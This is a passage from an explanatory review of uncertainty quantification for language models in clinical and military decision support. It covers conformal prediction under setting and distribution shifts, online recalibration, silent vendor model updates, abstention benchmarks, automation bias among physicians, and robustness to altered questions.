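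When the answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The breathless patient in the earlier example had 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 13% for a clot in the lung and 2% for asthma, and the system returned every option above 12%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives 74%, 22%, 4% and 0.1%, so the system no longer returns the clot. The diagnoses are still ranked in the same order, but the 12% threshold was set for probabilities at a temperature of 1.

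Exchangeable scores have the same distribution, so if a change of settings gives the calibration scores and the new score different distributions, they are not exchangeable. Doula and Mühlhäuser construct an extreme case in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so coverage is zero.

For the audit, they ran eight small open models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, and CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions. DBPedia-14 asks the model to sort texts into 14 categories, and MobileActions to choose an action on a phone. Three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits per weight) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) made twelve configurations. The table shows average coverage over the eight models, with a 90% target, when the system runs at 4 bits and a temperature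 of 0.5. "Matched" means that calibration used those settings too, and the next two columns summarise the other eleven calibrations. The last column pools calibration cases from all twelve. (The MobileActions row averages the published figures for each model.)

| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, mean | Mismatched, worst | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 | 0.686 |
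| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.898 |

On MMLU-Pro, the worst calibration left the right answer out of nearly half the sets, even though the questions and the trained model were the same. The failing sets averaged about 4.0 options, compared with 7.1 when the settings matched, so a user who didn't know the right answers could mistake the shorter lists for an improvement.

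The size and direction of the error varied between models. On DBPedia-14, average coverage with mismatched settings was 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B but 0.946, above the target, for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts how bad a mismatch will be, so an operator has to test each change.

Temperature probably accounts for most of the damage. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a mismatch in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause it, but their averages don't isolate quantization. Nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations also used a different temperature, even in the experiment meant to show the effect of precision. For multiple-choice questions, a developer could avoid the temperature problem by computing the score at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write its answers. That won't work for semantic entropy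 and other scores based on repeated answers, because a lower temperature makes the answers agree more often.

The audit has other limits. Hospitals and armed forces may use much larger models, and the drops may be a different size in those. Doula and Mühlhäuser also left out free text, which has no fixed list of answers to compare across settings. They tested a grid of twelve fixed configurations, not settings that drift over time.

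### Two conservative repairs and their price

The first repair, which Doula and Mühlhäuser call MAXTHR, calibrates each of the twelve configurations separately and always uses the highest threshold. A higher threshold can only add options to a set, so the 90% guarantee holds for all twelve configurations, but it doesn't extend to others.

The second, LATENT-ROBUST, estimates the current settings. It uses half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each configuration at a stricter 95% level. For a new question, it counts how many options each of the twelve thresholds would return. A small classifier, trained and calibrated on the other half of the data, uses those counts to list the plausible configurations, and the system applies the highest threshold on that list. The list may omit the true configuration up to 5% of the time, and the set of returned options may omit the right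 answer up to 5% of the time, so the overall guarantee is 90%.

This table gives the results for MMLU-Pro under the same running conditions, averaged over the eight models.

| Calibration | Coverage | Options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched settings | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| Mismatched settings, mean | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| MAXTHR | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| LATENT-ROBUST | 0.97 | 8.6 |

The more elaborate method returned larger sets. For two of the Qwen models it returned almost every option, and for Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14 it returned 10.8 of the 14 categories, compared with 3.5 for matched calibration and 6.0 for MAXTHR. An operator who can record the settings and calibrate with them should do so, because neither repair adds anything when the settings are known. Even with matched calibration, the sets are too long to help much, because these models are weak on this exam.

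### Weighting the old cases

When the cases have changed, the usual repair is to count the calibration cases that resemble the new ones more heavily. Let *r*(*x*) be how much more common an input *x* is under the new conditions than under the old. Each calibration case then gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}r(x_j)+r(x)}$$

where *x* is the new case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights of all calibration cases scoring that much or less add up to 1 − α. If every *r* is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If half the calibration patients were outpatients and half came through the emergency department, while a new clinic sees 90% outpatients, *r* is 1.8 for an outpatient and 0.2 for an emergency patient, so each outpatient's score counts nine times as much.

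The guarantee holds only if a given input still implies the same answers with the same probabilities. Weighting can therefore correct for a clinic with more outpatients, but not for an opponent who starts moving missile launchers in civilian lorries, because a lorry in the same photograph is now more likely to be carrying a launcher.

Someone also has to find *r*. The standard way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its output:

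$$r(x)=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{new})}$$

This works for a few measurements such as age and blood pressure. It tends to break down with text because the space of possible prompts is vast and the estimated ratios become extreme, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. A classifier might identify a new hospital's notes from their abbreviations alone, and then every old note gets a weight near zero and every new one a huge weight. Suppose the weights of 99 calibration cases add up to 99. If the new case has an *r* above 11, it takes more than a tenth of the total weight, so the calibration cases can no longer reach 90% and the system has to return every option.

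Lin and colleagues, who work at Berkeley and the reinsurer Munich Re, change the procedure in two places. They convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, and train the classifier on those lists. They also replace the new case's weight with the largest weight of any calibration case, so that one unusual prompt can't outweigh the rest. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new setting but not their correct answers, and it produces one threshold for the whole batch.

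The price is a weaker guarantee:

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\pi_i d_i]$$

Here π_i is the share of the total weight on calibration case *i*, and *d_i* is how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if that case and the new one are swapped. The loss is small if prompts with similar meanings produce similar scores. But nobody can calculate *d_i* without correct answers from the new setting, so the user doesn't know how far below 90% the true figure may be.

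When few old cases resemble the new ones, the sets grow. Lin and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size of the calibration cases, (Σ*r*)²/Σ*r*². If five of 99 cases share all the weight equally, the effective size is five. When it is below nine, a 90% target forces the system to return every option, as the ordinary rule does with fewer than nine calibration cases.

They tested the method on a version of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with 17 subjects and six options per question. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, across all 272 ordered pairs, with a 90% coverage target. Under ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with the largest gains where ordinary conformal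 prediction had failed worst. The prediction sets grew only modestly, but some pairs still missed the target.

A test that changes the subject, for example from law to physics, approximates a change of specialty reasonably well. It is less suited to a change of country or opponent, where the answers may change along with the questions. Lin and colleagues caution that a larger set does not mean the model has become more reliable, and that free text would need new scores.

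### Unknown mixtures of known groups

A hospital may know what kinds of patients exist without knowing tomorrow's proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier that estimates the probability λ_k that a new case belongs to group *k*. The threshold is the smallest *q* for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

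where group *k* has *n_k* calibration cases, of which *m_k*(*q*) score *q* or less. Take 99 emergency patients and 99 outpatients, and a threshold that covers 85 of the first and 98 of the second. For a new patient who is equally likely to belong to either group, the sum is 0.915 and the threshold will do. For one who is 80% likely to be an emergency patient, the sum is 0.876 and the threshold has to rise.

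A second version averages the classifier's estimates over a batch of new cases and uses one threshold for all of them. The classifier then only has to get the proportions right on average, which is much easier. A third version needs no group labels. It keeps only the calibration cases most similar to the new one (a tenth of them in the image test) and weights them by similarity, but it has no proof.

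The image test had a 95% target and used photographs from 26 groups of objects, mixed in random proportions to make 100 test environments. The ordinary threshold missed the target in some environments. The first two versions reached it in all of them, and the third in most. It was also safe to assume the worst group every time, but this made the sets much larger than necessary.

The language experiment used Llama-3-8B and a mixture of trivia and school mathematics questions, with a threshold on an uncertainty score set to flag a chosen share of the model's hallucinations. The ordinary threshold and the similarity method both came close to that share on average over 100 mixtures, but the ordinary threshold was further off in individual mixtures. Two kinds of cardiology patient might be harder to tell apart than trivia and mathematics questions.

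Groups can also be defined by which measurements a patient has, instead of by diagnosis. Hospitals differ in which tests they record, and *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes calibrating separately for patients with and without a measurement whose availability varies between sites. This is appealing because the hospital can always see which group a patient is in. All these methods assume that new cases come from groups already in the calibration data, which is not true of a new disease or a first encounter with an unfamiliar army.

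### Recalibrating as the truth arrives

Another approach drops exchangeability and corrects the threshold after each case. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. The system keeps a working error rate α_t and updates it whenever it learns whether the last set contained the right answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The error err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target α of 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.018, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises the rate by 0.002, so nine successes offset one miss.

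Adding up the updates over *T* cases shows why this works for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary picks:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the system returns every option and never misses, and at 1 it returns nothing and always misses. The limit on the gap between the average miss rate and the target therefore shrinks as the number of cases, *T*, grows. If the working rate starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the miss rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases. Because this rate is averaged over time, months of quiet with few misses can still offset a run of misses during a surprise attack.

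*Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that predicts the cost of a language-model workload. When a fixed threshold was calibrated on short conversations and used on long ones, its coverage was 98.8% against a 90% target, so its bounds were wider than necessary. The adaptive rule with γ = 0.02 brought coverage to 90.0%. In this system, the true cost is available as soon as each job ends.

In medicine, the correct answer often arrives long after the prediction. If a clinic sees 50 patients a day and biopsy results take two weeks, 700 cases are awaiting correction at any time. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that a delay of up to *D* rounds multiplies the constants in the guarantee by *D*. With 700 pending cases and the step above, the outstanding corrections could add up to 1.4 in one direction or 12.6 in the other, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.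 The clinic would need a far smaller step, so the procedure would adapt far more slowly. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests running several copies of the procedure in rotation so that each receives its answer before its next turn, but then each copy learns from only a fraction of the cases. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that the information must also still be useful when it arrives. A result from the peak of an influenza season may be a poor guide to the following month.

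The correct answer for some cases never becomes known. Patients sent home without a biopsy may not return, so the update rule would learn mainly from those who had one and would hold the target only for them. The problem is probably worse in military operations. Nobody may be able to inspect a building after a strike, and an opponent has strong reasons to hide what it contained. If a predicted attack does not happen, the prediction may have been false, or the defenders' alert may have deterred the attack. A unit is also more likely to learn the truth about targets it struck than about those it passed over. An update rule has little to learn from when most answers are missing, and it can settle on the wrong threshold when the known answers come from a selective set of cases.

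### When the vendor changes the model

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can record its settings, but one that rents a model over the internet may not know when they change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers and seven companies that host other firms' models. All nine developers offered dated version names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one fixed version, and only two published which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while the model behind it changed versions several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety documents. One person did the scoring from public material, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

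*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers for changes every hour for over four months. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and compares the average token probabilities with earlier ones. It found about 2.2 likely changes per service per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure (from only four services) and 0.8 at Chutes. Some of these may be changes in hardware or software rather than in the model, but those can also make a conformal threshold inaccurate.

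The test costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for asking exam questions every hour, and it can detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through a large marketplace returned the token probabilities it needs. The test also shows only that something changed, so the customer still has to find out whether the change matters.

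*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of a model by the share of a fixed set of requests on which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case on. This share needs a baseline, because even a single version can respond differently to the same request. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. If 40 of 1,000 requests change after an update, that could be ordinary noise. The measure also misses updates that turn right answers into wrong ones, because both count as answering, so the customer has to score correctness as well. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends blocking an update until it passes such tests. This helps only if the vendor lets the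 customer stay on the old version in the meantime.

Recalibrating after a change of model takes fairly little work for questions with fixed answers. The hospital runs its existing calibration cases through the new version, at the settings it will use, and computes a new threshold. Doctors don't need to label the cases again because the right answers haven't changed. Free text takes more work because someone has to judge each report the new version writes.

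When the patients change, the hospital needs recent cases with known answers to check whether the guarantee still holds. Suppose it checks 100 such cases and raises an alarm at 16 or more misses. If true coverage is still 90%, the alarm sounds about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 80%, it sounds about 87% of the time. A targeting cell can't run this check unless it can establish the truth about 100 recent cases.

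## Abstaining and handing doubtful cases to a person

An uncertainty score affects a patient or a target only through the action it leads to. The system's designers have to decide which scores lead it to answer, abstain, ask for more information or refer the case to a person. The simplest rule uses one confidence threshold, above which the system answers and below which a person decides. Ideally the threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, as in the earlier example of referrals to a specialist. A hospital may also have to base it on how many referred cases its doctors can review in a day.

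Asking for more information makes sense when a particular fact would separate the remaining possibilities, which a conformal set can list. If the set for a breathless patient contains pneumonia and a clot in the lung, the system can request a scan of the lung's blood vessels. If it contains every possible diagnosis, the system hasn't narrowed them down and should refer the patient. If it contains one diagnosis, the system can answer, provided the hospital has measured the error rate of single diagnoses separately, since that can be much higher than the overall rate. For a doubtful shape under a camouflage net, the system could request another drone pass, refer the case to an analyst with a different source, or leave the site off the target list.

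### Error rate against answer rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and 60 of the errors are among them, 40 errors remain in 800 answers. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the system also withholds 140 correct answers. The table compares this result with those of a useless confidence score and a perfect one.

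| Rule | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Withhold the 200 least confident | 800 | 40 | 5% | 140 |
| Withhold 200 at random | 800 | 80 | 10% | 180 |
| Withhold 100, with a perfect score | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Each threshold gives one pair of figures, an answer rate and an error rate, and together the pairs form a curve. Rank the *n* answers from most to least confident, and let *e_i* be 1 if the answer in place *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. A system that gives only the top *k* answers has

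$$\text{answer rate}=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{error rate}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

With a useless score, the curve is flat, with an error rate of 10% at every answer rate. With a perfect score, the error rate stays at zero up to an answer rate of 90% and then climbs to 10%. Real scores fall in between. The token-probability cut-off that Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o is one point on such a curve, with an answer rate of 72% and an error rate of about 2%. The area under the curve summarizes the score (0.10 for the useless score here and about 0.005 for the perfect one), but two models with the same area can have different error rates at the answer rate a clinic uses. The curve also depends on the cases used to draw it, so a hospital with different patients has to draw its own.

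Nothing on the curve describes what happens to the withheld cases. If the system answers a share *a* of the questions with error rate *e*, and the person who gets the rest is wrong on a share *h* of them, then

$$\text{total error}=a\,e+(1-a)\,h$$

In the example, the total error rate is 4% plus a fifth of *h*. It falls to 4% if the doctor gets every referred case right, and to 6% if the doctor gets 10% of them wrong. If the doctor gets 30% wrong, the total is 10%, the same as without referral. The referred cases may well be harder than average, so the doctor's usual error rate is probably too low a value for *h*.

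### MedAbstain: an explicit option to decline

MedAbstain, a benchmark from January 2026, tests whether models decline medical questions when they should. *Knowing When to Abstain* describes the design. It uses 1,007 questions in the style of US licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical reasoning questions. Each question comes in four versions:

1. the original;
2. the original with "abstain" added as an option in a random position;
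3. a version from which GPT-4.1-mini has removed the most important clue;
4. a version with the clue removed and the option added.

The researchers ran about two dozen models, mostly small or medium-sized open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't include OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release their token probabilities. For each version, they recorded accuracy, the share of questions on which the model abstained, and the size of the conformal sets at a 90% target. The table gives some of the AMBOSS results for models that answered directly, without worked examples.

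| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, clue removed | Abstained, original plus option | Abstained, clue removed plus option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55% | 43% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 36% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 30% | 19% | 26% |

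Averaged over the models, adding the option to abstain increased the size of the sets far more than removing the clue did, and the paper concludes that an explicit option matters more than altered questions. One reason is that the prompt says exactly one choice is correct and asks for the model's "best effort", so without the option a model has no way to decline, even when a clue is removed.

Some of the growth in the sets, though, comes simply from having one more option to include. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step, its sets grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, its sets grew from 2.41 to 2.72 with the added option and to 3.28 with the clue removed, so the missing clue had the larger effect for this model.

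The abstentions also followed the missing information only loosely. Qwen2.5-7B declined 37% of the complete questions and 45% of the incomplete ones. Its choices of what to decline were better than random, since its error rate was about 46% on the complete questions it answered, compared with 55% when it had to answer them all. GPT-4.1 never abstained and got 40% of the incomplete questions wrong. None of the four GPT models abstained on any AMBOSS question in any condition, a result so uniform that it may partly reflect how their answers were read in the experiment.

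Larger models did not abstain more reliably, as the three Qwen2.5 rows show. Worked examples raised abstention in some models and lowered it in others. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, and Qwen's "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. The paper doesn't test why, but the pattern would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing.

Annotators also checked 49 of the altered questions for the Qwen models and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on only 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. The paper reports this as 71% precision (5 of 7), but with so few abstentions the figure could easily have been 50% or 90%.

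### Fewer false reassurances from a cautious threshold

A model can also look safer than doctors just by raising the alarm more often. After an aneurysm has bled around the brain, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI), a loss of blood supply that typically appears between days 3 and 14. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 216 such patients from an intensive care unit in Antalya. It rated each patient's risk as low, moderate or high using data up to day 1, then day 3, then day 5. Two specialists with 14 and 16 years in intensive care did the same without seeing the outcomes. DCI developed in 60 patients and did not in 141. The main analysis excluded the other 15 cases because they were unclear.

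| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | The two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the three stages | 0.70–0.75 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Patients with DCI rated low risk (false reassurance) | 3–12% | 12–23% |
| All ratings that were "low" | 22% | about 40% |
| Patients without DCI rated low risk | 31% | about 53% |

The model wrongly reassured 7, 3 and 2 of the 60 affected patients at the three stages, while each specialist reassured between 7 and 14. But its AUC was no better than theirs, so it was no better at telling affected patients from unaffected ones. It called fewer people low-risk, so at each stage about 30 more of the 141 unaffected patients would have had unnecessary monitoring or scans. A specialist could have cut false reassurances in the same way, and would have had none by never calling anyone low-risk. Ay and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the trade-off may be acceptable for a serious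 and treatable complication. That depends on how the cost of extra scans and beds compares with the harm of a missed case.

The model's confidence would have been a poor guide to which of its ratings to refer to a person. Its confidence averaged 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of the predictions it made with at least 75% confidence were wrong. Asking the model again would not have helped much, because three runs on 20 patients gave nearly identical risk ratings.

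The claim that the model matched the specialists is also weaker than the AUCs suggest. The specialists chose among four probability ranges, while the model gave exact percentages, which allow a finer ranking. When the researchers put the model's percentages into the same four ranges, its AUC on day 1 fell to 0.67, and they could no longer show that it was non-inferior to the specialists. The study covers one hospital and leaves out patients who died before day 5.

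### Automation bias

A referral helps only if the person who receives it judges the case well. Someone must also notice errors in the answers the system did not refer. Automation bias undermines both tasks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag.

Psychologists first described the bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest medical experiment on it. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very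 experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

If these figures held for the 1,000 questions, much of the gain from abstaining would disappear. Suppose reviewers see the model's answer to each referred question and correct only one in five of the wrong answers. Then 48 of the 60 referred errors remain, and with the 40 that the system never referred, the total is 88, only 12 fewer than the original 100. If reviewers correct 45%, the total is 73. These totals are only illustrations, because the radiologists had been led to trust the system and were not making decisions about real patients. A referral that shows doubt might also make reviewers more careful.

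Generated text has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, each of whom had 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with correct advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

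*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes.

Experts working on their own tasks seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Doctors can also err the other way, by rejecting correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first accepted correct advice only 10% of the time, while those who were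 right at first resisted wrong advice 86% of the time. Doctors like these would make few commission errors on referred cases, but they would also reject most of the model's good advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real-world trial that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments, because a classifier could not tell their notes from those of physicians who did not use the chatbot. This rules out wholesale copying but is little evidence of what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

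### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Telling people how sure a model is seems an obvious way to keep them from deferring too much, but one difficulty is that models sound sure by default. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that users take unhedged statements as confident. In experiments with lay users in several languages, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of answers worded with extra certainty. Multiplying this rate by how often each model worded a wrong answer so firmly gives the chance that a user relies on a confident error, which was almost 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

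According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), controlled studies show that uncertainty language affects how far people rely on a model, and that access to sources may help them spot wrong answers. However, citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. A general warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had 175 students play clinicians classifying tissue samples, and reports that those warned about the AI's errors adopted less of its bias. The students were classifying coloured cells for an imaginary disease, so the result may not hold for clinicians treating real patients.

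The best evidence for clinicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. The physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average judgement of three other language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

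Because the physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which one worked. Other models may also find planted errors unusually easy to notice, whereas three models that learned from the same textbooks could all miss a natural error, which would produce a green light. Still, the rating came from outside the model that gave the advice, which is sensible when a model's own confidence is as uninformative as it was for DCI. Ay and colleagues warn that showing clinicians such confidence values could create unwarranted trust.

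A list of alternative diagnoses also conveys uncertainty, but it did not help radiologists in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' gain over working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy |
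|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% (80% for any of the five) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

In one adjusted analysis, the radiologists with the ranked list did 4.8 points worse than those without any AI. The unadjusted figure is fairer because that analysis controlled for how long they took and how long the AI's text was, which the format affects. A trade press report on the study, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, adds that the list raised the risk of following wrong advice.

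Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch errors. Better advice may explain part of the gain, since the last column shows that the radiologists given the reasoning also received the most accurate advice. With 20 cases, the difference between 65% and 80% is three patients.

Other displays have failed too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a decision aid for diagnosing autism and found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the aid on, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not track whether the aid was right.

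Training seems to matter as much as the display. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 breast-imaging residents saw AI risk estimates, and the more senior residents were far less influenced by them, though 20 people is weak evidence for an effect that large.

### What a reviewer needs to catch errors

**Time.** In the example, the system refers 200 of every 1,000 questions. At five minutes each they take almost 17 hours, so one doctor reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes per case. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links some cases of overreliance to time pressure, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the evidence mixed and suggests the effect depends on the task. The evidence on effort is clearer. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report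 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An interface should therefore make rejecting an answer as quick as accepting it.

A reviewer needs evidence beyond the model's summary to judge whether the summary is true. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can increase it otherwise. For a discharge summary, the reviewer needs a link from each claim to the line in the notes that supports it. For a proposed target, the reviewer needs a source that the model did not use, because an analyst who rereads the same planted report will reach the same wrong conclusion.

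Reviewers can also reach their own view before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce overreliance, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that it takes effort. The order may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

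People who get too many false alarms stop using a warning system, and accurate models make this problem worse. In the example, 60 of the 200 referrals are real errors. Suppose a better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 answers, and its score still refers 60% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. It then refers 6 errors and about 158 right answers. The workload falls by only about a fifth, but just one in 27 referrals is now a real error. After a few dozen false alarms, the reviewer will probably stop looking hard. The threshold therefore has to change with the model so that fewer answers are referred, which leaves more errors unreviewed.

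Some of the unreferred answers need checking too, because 40 of the 800 that the first system gave are wrong. If a hospital rechecks 50 of the 800 answers at random, it will find two or three errors on average, with about a 7% chance of finding none. These checks show whether the error rate has drifted from the one in the test. A hospital can also test its reviewers by adding answers with known errors to their queue, as the trials did, and counting how many they catch.

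## How medical models hold up when the question is altered

A test score shows how often a model was right, but not whether it was right for medical reasons. To find out, researchers alter a question and compare the model's answers before and after. Some alterations should not change the answer. For example, a patient with chest pain needs the same care whether or not her message contains typing errors. But if a tester replaces the right diagnosis in a list with "none of the other answers", the model should switch to that option. A model that changes its advice because of typing errors, or picks one of the remaining wrong diagnoses, is probably relying on something other than the medical facts.

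### Counting flips as well as errors

The usual measure is the fall in accuracy, which can hide most of the effect. Let *b* be the number of answers that go from right to wrong after the alteration and *c* the number that go from wrong to right, out of *n* questions. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{flip rate}\ge\frac{b+c}{n}$$

If altering 1,000 patients' questions turns 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by one percentage point, but at least 11% of patients get different advice, and more if some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern for general questions. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by at most half a percentage point at each of four reasoning settings, but individual answers still changed. Some answers change even when the question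 doesn't, because models draw tokens at random, so a fair test also reruns the unaltered questions and subtracts the changes that result.

Accuracy can also fall without calibration getting worse. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the original questions with 90% confidence, and on 60% of the altered ones. If its confidence drops to 60%, it is still well calibrated, and a system with a confidence threshold will refer many of the harder questions to a person. If its confidence stays at 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.30, and users get no warning. Few studies of altered medical questions measure confidence, so most can't distinguish these two cases.

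### Questions that punish the familiar answer

One study that measured both is by Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to exploit the Einstellung effect, a habit of reaching for a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. They used three devices:

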